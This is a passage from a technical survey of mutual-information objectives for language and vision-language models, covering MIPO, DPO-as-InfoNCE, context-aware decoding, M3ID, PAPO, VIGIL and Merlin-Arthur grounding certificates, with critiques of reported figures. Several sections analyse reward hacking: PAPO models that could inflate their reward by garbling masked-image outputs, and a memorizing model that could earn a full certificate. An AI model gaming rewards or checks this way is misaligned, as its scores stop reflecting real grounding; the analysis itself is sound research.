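The benchmarks are another source of uncertainty. On GPQA's four-option questions, all the models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so a gain could simply mean that more answers were in a readable format. TruthfulQA accepts "I have no comment" as a correct answer, and the model with the rewritten principles gave that reply when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Without the reasoning step, it correctly said that they are generally harmless.

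### Adapting answers to a user

Personalization replaces the constitution with information about a user. A mathematician and a twelve-year-old who ask for an explanation of random variables should get different answers. *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) uses a method called MIPO to train models to do this. The model answers a question twice, once with the user's context and once either without it or with another user's context. DPO then trains the model to prefer the first answer to the second.

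With one answer of each kind, the DPO loss has the same form as InfoNCE with two candidates. Its ideal critic is the pointwise mutual information between answer and context in the original model:

log [ π₀(y|x,c) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π₀ is the original model, x the question and c the context. Training therefore favors answers that the context made more likely. Suppose a technical answer has a 60% probability with the context and 20% without it, while a generic one has 40% and 80%. The ratios are 3 and 0.5. At the simplest setting of DPO, the new probabilities are proportional to 0.6 × 3 and 0.4 × 0.5, so the technical answer's probability rises to 90%.

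The original model stays fixed, so training cannot raise the reward just by making answers less probable when the context is absent. Nam and colleagues also tested a reward computed with the model being trained, and they suspect that its poor results came from reward hacking.

The table shows how often a judge rated the model's answer at least as good as a reference answer, averaged over three test sets. "Prompt only" means the model saw the context but had no extra training. The two "live" columns use information measured in the model being trained.

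| Model | Prompt only | Live information | Live information plus AI judge | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4 | 78.6 | 82.9 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3 | 36.3 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9 | 63.3 | 66.1 | 70.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0 | 68.6 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

SAMI and MIPO performed about equally well, especially considering that the MIPO figures use the best of several ways of choosing rejected answers. Both helped small models a lot and the 7-billion-parameter model only a little. At that size, the best method combined the live information reward with scores from an AI judge, so measuring information in the model being trained is not always harmful. Nam and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and four stronger AI judges preferred MIPO's answers to those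 from prompting alone 54% to 62% of the time.

These results depend on AI judges, and the check on the judges for the smaller models was lenient. Nam and colleagues report that these judges agreed with real users about 92% of the time, but this counts every tie as agreement. A judge that gave all answers the same score would reach 100%. One small model did reach 100% on one dataset while ranking only 6% of pairs correctly. Without ties, the judges used for the table were right 63% to 78% of the time.

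Echoing is a problem here too. One user asked for sensitivity to dietary restrictions, cultural tastes and health, then asked why a person in a dialogue had chosen to go out for a salad. The MIPO model's answer has headings for "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes" and "Health-Related Matters", and says the person might have a cultural preference for salads, though nothing indicates that this was the reason. A judge told to reward attention to the user's context may well prefer such an answer.

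Math and multiple-choice science questions can be scored without the judge, because their answers are right or wrong. For these questions, the rejected answer was one the model had written for a different question. Average accuracy rose from 37.7% to 45.3% for the smallest Llama model, but only from 91.7% to 92.2% for the largest Qwen model. The objective rewards an answer for fitting its question, not for being correct, so it may have helped mainly by getting weak models to address the question they were asked.

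### Preference training as information estimation

Some researchers describe ordinary preference training as a form of mutual information maximization. In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues use this view to design a method that avoids the usual assumption about how score differences translate into preferences. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, by Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed version of this view.

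They imagine that preferred answers come from one model and rejected answers from another, and aim to raise the information that the trained model shares with the first. They start from the Donsker–Varadhan bound with a critic T, and replace its shuffled pairs with an equal mixture of preferred and rejected answers. With one answer of each kind, the objective becomes, apart from a constant,

log s( T(preferred) − T(rejected) )

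where s is again the logistic function. This is the usual objective for training a reward model. If T is β times the log ratio of the answer's probability in the trained model to its probability in the original one, the formula becomes DPO.

The algebra leads to the right losses, but the starting point is doubtful. Mutual information needs a joint distribution, and two models that answer the same question independently share no information once the question is fixed. It is sounder to relate the loss to the information between a pair of answers and the label that marks the preferred one. If the answers appear in random order, the label has an entropy of ln 2, and ln 2 minus the loss is a lower bound on that information. The dataset fixes the amount of information and training only tightens the bound, so a lower loss does not mean that the model has become more dependent on human preferences.

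Lv and colleagues use their interpretation to explain two known failures, one of which is that reinforcement learning rarely teaches a model an answer it almost never produces. They prove that the training signal for an answer shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The limitation is real, but a simpler explanation is that a model can't earn rewards for answers it never tries.

The other failure is that DPO sometimes lowers the probability of preferred answers as well as rejected ones. Lv and colleagues point out that if the rejected answer is 100 times less probable than the preferred one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability as to the preferred answer's. However, the loss uses log-probabilities, and it is equally sensitive to those of both answers, in opposite directions. The imbalance therefore cannot by itself explain why preferred answers become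 less probable. Words that the two answers share may matter more.

Their remedy replaces the Donsker–Varadhan bound with one based on another divergence, and they report results on reasoning and math benchmarks that match or beat those of existing methods. The new loss contains this term for the preferred answer:

log(1 + 1/ρ) + ½ log(1 + ρ)

where ρ is the answer's probability in the trained model divided by its probability in the original one. The term is lowest at ρ = 2, so it pushes the probability of a preferred answer up until it has doubled and resists any later fall. DPO depends only on the gap between the two answers and has no such target. That is enough to explain why the new method keeps preferred answers probable, without any appeal to better estimates of mutual information.

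## Grounding answers by comparing outputs with and without the input

A model that has a photograph or document to work from can still answer from memory. To see how far an answer depends on the input, researchers run the model twice on the same words, once with the input and once without it, and compare the probabilities:

score(y) = log p(y | question, input) − log p(y | question)

Suppose a model is describing a photograph of a kitchen, and the next word could be "fridge" or "toaster". The model gives them probabilities of 25% and 20% with the photograph. Without it, the probabilities are 50% and 2%, because most kitchens have a fridge. Each word's score is the log of its probability with the photograph divided by its probability without it. "Fridge" scores −0.69 nats and "toaster" scores +2.30, so the photograph is evidence for the toaster even though the model still ranks it second.

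Comparing the model's outputs with and without the photograph gives only a proxy for pointwise mutual information, because the output without the photograph may be far from the model's average output over all photographs.

Even so, the score depends on what is in the picture. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) reports a similar score for one caption about a cat: 0.92 with the matching photograph, 0.41 with a cat that doesn't fit the description, and −0.52 with a dog. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports that, when the model can see the image, it gives real objects in captions a higher probability on average than invented ones. Removing the image reverses the order.

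### Choosing words by the difference

The simplest use of the score leaves the model's weights alone and changes how it picks words. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, did this for text with context-aware decoding:

new p(y) ∝ p(y | question, document) × [ p(y | question, document) / p(y | question) ]^α

The number α sets the strength of the correction. If the document doesn't change the probability of any word, the formula has no effect. In the kitchen example, with the photograph in place of the document, setting α to 0.5 makes "toaster" 3.6 times as likely as "fridge".

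Context-aware decoding improved the summaries of all eight language models that Shi and colleagues tried. With LLaMA 30B, an automatic score for factual consistency on one set of news articles rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The largest gains came when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training. In one test, the document contained a random name in place of the right answer, and a response counted as correct if it repeated that name. LLaMA 30B repeated it 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% of the time with context-aware decoding.

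With the original documents, the same model improved from 23.8% to 34.0%, but two FLAN-T5 models got slightly worse, with the larger one falling from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues point out that FLAN-T5 had already been trained on these questions. When a model already knows the answer, the document adds little to that answer's probability, so the correction boosts the right answer less than some wrong ones.

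Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, brought the idea to pictures. They found that the image has less and less effect on the next word as a caption gets longer, while invented objects become more common. Their method, M3ID, therefore strengthens the correction as the caption grows. It picks the token y with the highest value of

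log p(y | text so far, image) + (e^λt − 1) × score(y)

where t counts the tokens so far. At λ = 0.02, the weight on the score is 0.22 at the tenth token, 1.7 at the 50th and 6.4 at the 100th. M3ID skips the correction when the model already gives some token a high probability, such as 30%, because words like "of" rarely need support from the picture.

With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, M3ID cut the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture from 7.4% to 5.5%, but the share of objects in the picture that the captions mentioned also fell slightly, from 55.2% to 54.0%. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 77.5%. Some of this gain probably comes from correcting a bias toward yes, not from better use of the image. The original model answered yes to 83.7% of the questions, although only half the objects were present,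 and M3ID reduced this to 61.8%. Subtracting the image-free output removes a bias toward yes that does not depend on the picture.

Because the score is a ratio, it can be very high for a word that is almost certainly wrong. Suppose a stray word in the kitchen example has a probability of one in a thousand with the photograph and one in a million without it. It scores 6.9 nats, three times as much as "toaster". At α = 0.5 this does no harm, since "toaster" remains 20 times as likely as the stray word. At α = 1 the stray word is half as likely as "toaster". Under M3ID with λ = 0.02, it would overtake "toaster" from the 39th token on. The 30% rule would not prevent this, because the model's most likely word has a probability of only 25%.

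Favero and colleagues mostly describe a milder failure in their experiments, in which the model leaves out the obvious. For example, a caption of a dog on a leash might omit the man holding it, because the leash already implies a person. A true statement that anyone could have guessed carries little information about the picture, so a method that maximizes information gives it little weight. When Favero and colleagues raised λ from about 0.02 to 0.1 with the smaller LLaVA model, coverage fell from 55.0% to 45.5%, and the share of invented objects rose from 5.8% to 7.2%.

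*HTDC* (2026) notes that running the model twice nearly doubles the computation needed for decoding, and that the resulting correction can go too far. It proposes applying the correction only at steps where the model's internal layers show signs of hesitation.

In *Grounding Language with Vision*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present C-PMI, a method that favors words relevant to the picture and also refines the model's internal representation of the picture toward the parts most relevant to the response. They report significantly fewer invented details without a loss of efficiency. If the response already contains a mistake, though, the second step may emphasize the parts of the picture that misled the model.

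### Text-to-image models

Image generators have long relied on the same subtraction. As Shi and colleagues point out, a diffusion model with "classifier-free guidance" predicts the noise in an unfinished picture both with and without the prompt, and then removes

(1 + α) × (noise predicted with the prompt) − α × (noise predicted without it)

The difference between the two predictions shows how to change the picture to raise its pointwise mutual information with the prompt. MINDE, the diffusion estimator described earlier, measures mutual information by squaring this same difference and adding up the results.

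In 2024, Chao Wang, Giulio Franzese and colleagues introduced MI-TUNE, which uses such an estimate for training. The generator draws several pictures for each prompt, estimates the pointwise mutual information between each picture and the prompt, and trains on the pictures with the highest estimates. The method needs no human ratings and no second model as judge. Wang and colleagues reported that the tuned model matched its prompts better than earlier methods, with no loss of image quality.

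Training on selected pictures is safer than training directly to raise the estimate, because the pictures all come from the original generator. But the same generator also scores them. If it tends to swap the colors in "a red book and a yellow vase" and gives the swapped picture a high score, training will reinforce the error.

### PAPO

PAPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, builds the comparison into reinforcement learning. They first examined 200 wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO, a standard method in which the model answers each question several times and learns from the answers that score above the group's average. In 67% of the cases, the model had misread the picture. GRPO rewards only the final answer, so PAPO adds a second term to the training goal:

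γ × KL( output with the full image ‖ output with the masked image )

The masked image is the full image with about 60% of its small square patches blacked out at random. The model responds to the full image, and the training program then calculates how probable the same response would have been given the masked image.

The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of picture-based questions, mostly in math and science. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The last column averages the percentage gains on the individual question sets.

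| Model size and method | Without PAPO | With PAPO | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 | 5.3% |
| 3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 4.4% |
| 7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 4.4% |
| 3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 | 5.5% |
| 7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | 17.5% |

The 17.5% gain overstates what PAPO adds, because the DAPO run it is compared with collapsed late in training. When Wang and colleagues added only an entropy penalty to that run, with no masked images, the average rose to 62.3, which leaves 0.9 points for the perception term.

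The 7B model's gain with GRPO also warrants caution. About 60% of it comes from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The plain 7B DAPO run reached 90.1% on that test without any perception term, even though it collapsed. When Wang and colleagues removed GRPO's drift penalty, the 7B model averaged 61.3 without PAPO and 61.5 with it.

The 2B and 3B runs with GRPO are the clearest tests of the perception term, because PAPO used no entropy penalty there and the term was the only change. The gains were modest, at 2.5 and 2.0 points, but they are hard to attribute to anything else.

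A hand count found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO than with GRPO. Wang and colleagues also followed up 60 perception errors made by the GRPO model. With PAPO, 41% of these answers became correct, 24% were still perception errors and 25% became other kinds of error. Since all 60 cases were failures, the GRPO model would probably have got some of them right on a second try.

PAPO did not make models rely on uninformative images. On text-only questions with a random-noise image attached, the 7B model scored 50.6% with PAPO and 50.8% without it, and the 3B model did slightly better with PAPO.

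### How PAPO collapses

PAPO gives one of the clearest examples of over-optimization among these methods. The table shows the 3B model's average score at different values of the weight γ.

| Weight γ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO alone) | 47.9 |
| 0.005 | 48.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.3 |
| 0.02 | 49.9 |
| 0.04 | 34.4 |

A collapsed model may start on the problem and then drift into unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated the responses of one collapsed 7B model about 18% less relevant to the question than those of the GRPO model. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token.

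One early sign is that more and more updates hit GRPO's limit on the size of a change. Another is that entropy rises for both the full and the masked image. Wang and colleagues also report a sharp fall in the perception loss. If they plotted the quantity that the optimizer minimizes, which is the negative of the divergence, then the divergence rose sharply.

Larger models collapse more easily. A weight of 0.02 was the best setting for the 3B model but made the 7B model collapse unless Wang and colleagues added further safeguards. Blacking out the whole image instead of 60% of it also caused collapse sooner.

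A blank image is risky because the divergence from a reference also counts any mismatch between that reference and the model's true average output. Consider questions with the answer A or B, each correct half the time. One model reads the picture, gives the right letter a probability of 0.99, and splits its answer evenly when the image is blank. Its divergence is 0.64 nats, and all of it is information. A second model says A with probability 0.99 for every picture and with probability 0.01 for a blank one. Its divergence is

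0.99 × log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.99) = 4.5 nats

although its answers carry no information about which picture it saw. The useless model would earn seven times the reward of the useful one.

PAPO's reward for correct answers discourages a model from always saying A, but no reward depends on whether the model answers sensibly when the image is masked. The first model could learn to answer a blank image with an unrelated word, leaving a probability of 0.5% each for A and B. Its divergence would then rise from 0.64 to 5.2 nats, even though its answers to real pictures stayed the same. With 60% masking, the black squares are still easy to recognize, so a model could learn to respond to them in a similar way.

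Real pictures would make a better reference. If the training program used InfoNCE with a batch of K pictures, a model that always outputs A would score zero, and no score could exceed log K, so training would not push the score up indefinitely. This would require K − 1 extra calculations for each response instead of one.

### The printed estimator

Wang and colleagues estimate the divergence from sampled responses with the formula

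r − log r − 1, where r = p(response | full image) / p(response | masked image)

This ratio is upside down. The formula is a standard one, but for responses sampled from the model being trained, r should be the reference probability divided by the model's own, as *kl estimators* (2026), a blog post on such formulas, defines it. Here that means masked over full. With the ratio that way up, r averages exactly 1, so the first and last terms cancel and the formula averages to the KL divergence. As printed, r averages 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence:

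χ² = Σ p(y | full)² / p(y | masked) − 1

The printed formula therefore averages to χ² − KL. When masking changes the output little, χ² is about twice the KL divergence, so the formula gives nearly the right value. When the two outputs are far apart, it gives a far larger one. For the model that always says A, it gives 92.5 instead of 4.5. If that model's probability of saying A when shown a blank image fell from 1% to 0.1%, the KL divergence would rise from 4.5 to 6.8 nats, but the printed formula would go from 92.5 to 972.

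If Wang and colleagues trained with the formula as printed, it rewarded the model far more strongly for ruining its masked output than a KL divergence would have. The error may be only in the write-up. Correcting the ratio would not by itself rule out a collapse, because a true KL divergence has no upper limit either. Anyone reusing the method should check which term the code puts in the numerator.

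### The entropy repair

Wang and colleagues tried four ways to keep a 7B run from collapsing. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model prevented the collapse and gave an average of 60.4. An entropy penalty on the full-image output gave 61.1, and entropy penalties on both the full-image and masked-image outputs gave 61.7, the best result. A penalty on the masked-image output alone only delayed the collapse. The double penalty prevented collapse at weights of 0.03 and 0.05 but not at 0.01, and it did not help at γ = 0.04.

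The penalty on the masked output does something different from what its name suggests. The training program calculates it on responses that the model wrote with the full image, so it is not the entropy of what the model would write with the masked one. Lowering it means making those responses more probable under the masked image, which is the opposite of what the perception term rewards. (With the signs as printed, both penalties would raise entropy, but the stated aim is to lower it.)

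In the best 7B run, the perception term had a weight of 0.02 and each penalty a weight of 0.05. If the ratio is not inverted, the perception term's downward push on the log-probability of a masked response can never exceed its weight, so the penalty always outweighs it and training makes the response more probable under the masked image. That would explain why the model stops degrading its masked output. The perception term still adds a push, with the full image, toward the tokens that the picture makes more likely. This could improve grounding, but the entropy penalties might account for much of the gain. Wang and colleagues tested an entropy penalty without the perception term for DAPO but not for the 7B model with GRPO.

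### Training on preferences between seeing and not seeing

Other methods use the comparison for preference training with DPO. Favero and colleagues generated the preferred captions with M3ID and the rejected captions without the image, so they needed no human labels. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, this training reduced the rate of invented objects slightly further, from 5.5% to 5.3%, and raised accuracy on POPE from 77.5% to 79.2%. The rejected captions come from the original model, so the model in training cannot improve its score by getting worse when it has no image.

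VIGIL, by Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, does use the current model's image-free output. To make the model blind, they leave the picture in place but block the connections through which the text positions read it. They then add this loss for each preferred response:

−log s( β × [ change when seeing − change when blind ] )

Each change is the response's log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under a frozen copy, and s is the logistic function. The loss falls when training raises the response's log-probability more with the image than without it.

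On the hardest POPE questions, VIGIL raised a 7B model's score to 86.9, compared with 82.8 for ordinary DPO. For a 72B model, the gain was 5.3 points. VIGIL also raised the 7B model's score on locating a described object in a picture from 45.2% to 49.5%, although training had included no locations. Scores on text-only general knowledge and math tests barely changed.

Blocking the connections worked better than altering the image. It scored 86.9 on the hard questions, compared with 85.9 for a shuffled image, 85.6 for a blurred one and 84.7 for a black one. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because a corrupted image is too unlike the model's training data, which is consistent with the trouble that fully black images caused in PAPO.

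In one comparison, the VIGIL paper overstates its method's gain over DPO on the easiest POPE questions. It reports a gain of 5.7 points, from 82.8 to 88.5. But the main results list 82.8 as DPO's score on the hardest questions and 86.2 on the easiest, so the true gain is 2.3 points.

Xiao and colleagues also measured the score itself, on questions that depend heavily on the picture:

| Training | Score with minus without the image | Entropy when blind |
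|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 2.1 | 0.65 |
| VIGIL | 7.2 | 1.88 |

They take the higher entropy without the image as proof that the model now relies on the picture. Wang and colleagues treat the same change as a symptom of collapse and penalize it. Neither reading is right in general. Without the image, a model should be as uncertain as the true range of answers warrants. Too little entropy means its guesses are overconfident, and too much means training has damaged its output without the image. Without separate figures for the probabilities with and without the image, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 2.1 to 7.2 came from better use of the image.

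VIGIL has a safeguard that PAPO lacks. It multiplies the new loss by 1 − tanh(|score|), which shrinks as the score grows. The loss keeps 24% of its weight at a score of 1 nat and only 4% at 2 nats. This should remove most of the pressure to widen the gap indefinitely, which makes an average score of 7.2 rather surprising.

Xiao and colleagues then combined VIGIL with visual contrastive decoding, which subtracts the output for a degraded image at every step. On the hard POPE questions, the subtraction raised the score of a model without VIGIL from 80.5 to 84.0, but it raised VIGIL's score only from 86.9 to 87.1 and took 79% longer. Training therefore seems to provide most of the subtraction's benefit without slowing the model down in use.

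Other successors to PAPO are more selective about where they apply the score. VPPO, which Huang describes in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, gives more weight to responses that depend on the picture and updates the model only on the tokens that depend on it most. Unlike PAPO, it therefore does not update the model on ordinary connecting words.

The comparison may not be necessary. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) describes a method for text that puts a relevant document before each training response and trains the model on the response alone. The method never runs the model without the document. Across eleven sets of questions and three base models, accuracy was 5.5 points higher on average than with ordinary instruction training. On questions where the document conflicts with common knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 60.7% to 72.3%.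 However, the model gradually forgets what it knew, so the researchers suggest switching to an ordinary model when there is no document.

### Using the input and using it correctly

A model can depend completely on a picture and still be wrong. If it confuses the two hands of a clock, its answer still changes with every picture, so a score that compares its outputs with and without the picture may be as high as for a model that tells the time correctly. In many of the perception errors that Wang and colleagues counted, the model likewise used the picture but misread it. In one, it attached the label x to the wrong side of a geometric figure.

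PAPO relies on its reward for correct answers to teach the model to use the input correctly, and VIGIL relies on its preferred responses. Context-aware decoding has neither, so it makes a model follow its document more closely whether or not the document is right, and this counts as success on the test with swapped names. Following the document more closely is useful when it is newer than the model's training data but harmful when it contains an error.

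The score can still help predict which answers are correct. *MIRL* (2026) sampled several attempts at each question, grouped them by the estimated mutual information between the picture and the model's description of it, and measured accuracy in each group. On one math test, accuracy rose from about 32% in the lowest group to 80% in the highest. Across six tests, the correlation between the score and accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, excluding questions the model could answer without the picture. These figures compare groups, so the correlation for single attempts is probably weaker. *MIRL* mainly uses the score to decide which attempts get more computing time. In that role, an inflated score wastes computing time but does not directly train the model to behave badly.

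To test directly whether a model uses images correctly, one could ask it the same question about two images that call for different answers, and give credit only if it gets both right. A model that ignores the images would fail, and so would one that reacts to them but misreads them. The test includes no blank or masked images, so a model could not pass by giving strange answers to them.

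## Certifying that an answer came from a document

Researchers can hide the sentences in a document that decide the answer and count how often the model then declines to answer, instead of comparing the model's probabilities with and without the document. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) train language models this way and convert two test percentages into a lower bound on mutual information.

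The method takes its names from interactive proofs, a topic in complexity theory. Arthur is the language model. Merlin is a procedure that keeps the deciding evidence and hides other parts of the document, while Morgana hides the evidence and keeps the rest. Arthur should answer from Merlin's version and abstain on Morgana's, but the prompt doesn't indicate which version Arthur has.

*Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu's blog post about the same project at the company Aleph Alpha, gives the example of a buyer who reports a defect by signed letter 15 working days after finding it. One clause of the contract sets a limit of ten working days, and another requires written notice. Merlin's version keeps the deadline, so Arthur should answer that the notice is late. Morgana's version has only the clause requiring written notice, which the buyer obeyed. A model that always answers may conclude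 that the notice is valid, but Arthur should reply that the contract doesn't settle the question.

The method adapts an earlier one for classifiers. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used that earlier method to show why a helper alone is not enough. They trained a classifier to accept only men, using a single field from each person's census record, and penalized Merlin for choosing the sex field. Merlin learned to show education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of field revealed the person's sex. Morgana can exploit such a code by showing working hours for men and education for women. When training also required resistance to Morgana, Merlin either showed the sex field or, under a heavier penalty, could no longer convey the person's sex, and accuracy fell to 45%.

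### Choosing sentences and training the model

A document of 40 sentences has over a trillion possible selections, too many to try. Deiseroth and colleagues use AtMan, which hides one sentence at a time by blocking the model's attention to it and records how the answers' probabilities change. Merlin hides the sentences whose removal leaves the right answer most probable, while Morgana hides those whose removal makes a wrong answer most probable. Both hide 60% of the document, so the amount of hidden text doesn't reveal which procedure prepared it.

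Each training example contributes three losses:

- For the original document, −log P(right answer), with a weight of 0.25.
- For Merlin's version, −log P(right answer), with a weight of 0.5.
- For Morgana's version, −½ [log P(right answer) + log P("Reject")], with a weight of 0.25.

A larger weight on Morgana's version makes the model more cautious. The program rebuilds both versions at every step, so when the model starts to rely on a new cue, Morgana can hide that cue too.

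Deiseroth and colleagues accept either abstention or the right answer on Morgana's version, because the remaining text sometimes still supports the answer. But their loss is lowest, at 0.69 nats, when the model gives each response a probability of 50%. It rises to 2.31 when the model abstains with 99% probability and gives the right answer with 1%, so it discourages consistent abstention even when the evidence is gone. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a loss based on the total probability of the two responses, so it doesn't depend on how the model divides that probability between them. In Parcalabescu's more recent account, abstention is the only correct response to Morgana's version.

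The reinforcement-learning version uses GRPO, which PAPO also builds on. The model earns a reward for answering correctly on the original and on Merlin's version, and for abstaining on Morgana's. Training requires only questions with known answers, because Morgana creates the unanswerable cases.

Neither form of training has mutual information in its objective. Researchers calculate it afterward, so the model cannot earn a higher reward by exploiting a critic or distorting a reference distribution.

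### From two error rates to bits

Completeness is the share of questions that Arthur answers correctly when given Merlin's version. Soundness is the share on which he avoids a wrong answer when given Morgana's. The corresponding error rates are c for completeness and s for soundness.

The bound comes from Wäldchen and colleagues, who consider inputs from two equally common classes. In each class, Merlin's evidence convinces Arthur for a share of at least 1 − c. If the same evidence also occurred in the other class, Morgana could use it there to fool Arthur, but Morgana succeeds for at most a share s. Among the inputs with convincing evidence, the share from the wrong class is therefore at most s / (1 − c + s). Adding c for the cases where Merlin fails gives

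effective error = c + s / (1 − c + s)

Someone who saw only Merlin's evidence could guess the class with at most this error rate. The class has an entropy of one bit, and the uncertainty that remains is at most the binary entropy h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). Therefore

certified information = 1 − h(effective error)

When the two error rates are equal, the effective error is simply their sum.

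| Completeness and soundness (each) | Effective error | Remaining uncertainty, bits | Certified, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 5% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 87.5% | 25% | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The certified amount falls to zero at an effective error of 50%. It has to stay at zero for errors above 50%, even though the formula would rise again.

For language models, Deiseroth and colleagues reduce every answer to right or wrong. The meaning of the one bit is less obvious here because every question has its own right answer. The simplest interpretation is that the bit is a fair coin toss that decides whether Arthur gets Merlin's version or Morgana's. If Arthur answers in one case and abstains in the other, its response reveals the result of the toss. If soundness requires abstention, a guess based on the response is wrong at most (c + s)/2 of the time. This is never more than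 the effective error, so the formula gives a valid lower bound on the information Arthur's response carries about which version it received.

### Counting instead of estimating densities

Most estimators of mutual information have to learn a probability ratio. Calculating it directly would require many inputs that contain the same evidence, but Wäldchen and colleagues point out that any piece of complex data large enough to indicate the class will probably appear only once. A generative model could fill in the missing parts, but it can hide a classifier's mistakes. If it adds water around a cut-out ship, a classifier that recognizes only water will seem to have recognized the ship.

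The Merlin–Arthur bound can be calculated from only two percentages. With 1,000 test questions, an error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, however long the documents are. A one-bit bound is also far below the sampling limit that makes large lower bounds impractical to certify.

In exchange, the bound cannot exceed one bit per answer. The random 40-digit code described earlier carries 133 bits, but a model that copied it perfectly would get the same score as one that correctly answered a yes-or-no question.

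The score also covers only the test questions that the model answers correctly from the full document. On hard questions, low completeness may simply mean that the model isn't capable enough. To account for this, Deiseroth and colleagues first proposed dividing the certified information by the information implied by the model's accuracy. With completeness and soundness of 90%, the certified amount is 0.28 bits. An accuracy of 90% would then give a ratio of 0.52, but an accuracy of 75% would give 1.47, and a share can't exceed 1. They therefore use only the correctly answered questions, and Parcalabescu calls the result the grounding score. It can't show whether the model invented its wrong answers, which a user would want to know.

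Completeness and soundness describe a whole set of questions, so a number based on them doesn't apply "to a single answer after the fact", although Parcalabescu writes that it does. Merlin and Morgana also need the right answer to choose their sentences, so nobody can run them on a question whose answer is unknown.

### What training changed

Parcalabescu reports results for four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on five sets of questions. When the document lacked the evidence, Merlin–Arthur training reduced wrong answers by up to 35 percentage points compared with the original instruction-tuned models, and by 18 to 20 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Every model was prompted to abstain if the document did not support an answer. The grounding score rose by up to 0.38 and reached 0.55 to 0.6 in five of six settings, which corresponds to an effective error of 8% to 9%. A score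 in this range does not mean that more than half of each answer's content came from the document.

The January 2026 version of the paper gives more detail for three of the question sets and three models of up to 4 billion parameters. The table shows the range across the models, and its last column applies the formula to each model's published percentages.

| Questions and training | Completeness | Soundness | Published score | Score from the formula |
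|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0, ordinary | 99% | 78–84% | 0.34–0.45 | 0.29–0.39 |
| SQuAD2.0, Merlin–Arthur | 95–99% | 96–98% | 0.58–0.62 | 0.63–0.72 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary | 98–99% | 24–28% | 0 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, Merlin–Arthur | 90–94% | 90–92% | 0.31–0.37 | 0.28–0.42 |
| TriviaQA, ordinary | 98–99% | 91–95% | 0.03–0.25 | 0.55–0.64 |
| TriviaQA, Merlin–Arthur | 99–100% | 85–93% | 0.29–0.61 | 0.44–0.65 |

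The improvement is clearest on HotpotQA, which has no unanswerable questions. Before training, the models' soundness there was between 35% and 51%, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it.

On TriviaQA, the published scores don't match the formula. The smallest model had 99% completeness and 91% soundness after either kind of training, yet its published scores are 0.03 and 0.29. Deiseroth and colleagues may have calculated the errors separately for different groups of questions and used the worst, as the original theorem requires. If the percentages in the table are the right inputs, Merlin–Arthur training had no consistent advantage on TriviaQA.

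Accuracy with the full document stayed within 3 points of ordinary fine-tuning in all nine comparisons. Completeness on HotpotQA was 5 to 8 points lower, so the models more often failed to answer correctly even though the sentences chosen by Merlin were meant to keep the evidence. Choosing the sentences also makes training slower. For the smallest model on SQuAD2.0, it adds 3 seconds to an ordinary step of about 6 seconds.

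Parcalabescu also describes a test on 100 legal questions about a planned hydrogen pipeline in Germany. The case file answered 78 of them and left 22 open. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the reinforcement-learning version of Merlin–Arthur training, on very different data, recognized 20 of the 22 open questions. The same model without that training recognized 11, and the best of four commercial models available in August 2026 recognized 16. Each model answered only once, so the lead over the best commercial model could be due to chance.

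Here too, the Merlin–Arthur model's caution led it to abstain on questions that the file answered. The most accurate model overall, Claude Opus 4.8, gave 15 wrong verdicts, so it got at most 85 questions right. The Merlin–Arthur model was no more accurate but gave only 5 wrong verdicts, so it must have abstained on at least 10 of the 78 questions that the file answered. That may be a good trade for a lawyer who can look up the answer, but a soundness score does not measure how often a user would have to look it up.

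### When the certificate can be wrong

In the January 2026 version, a correct answer to Morgana's version counts as sound. A model that has memorized every answer in the test and ignores the documents would therefore score 100% on both completeness and soundness, and the formula would certify a full bit. Wäldchen and colleagues could safely accept correct answers because their classifier saw only the selected evidence, but a language model also sees the question and may remember the answer. Parcalabescu's stricter definition fixes this by requiring the model to abstain, so the memorizing model's soundness would be zero.

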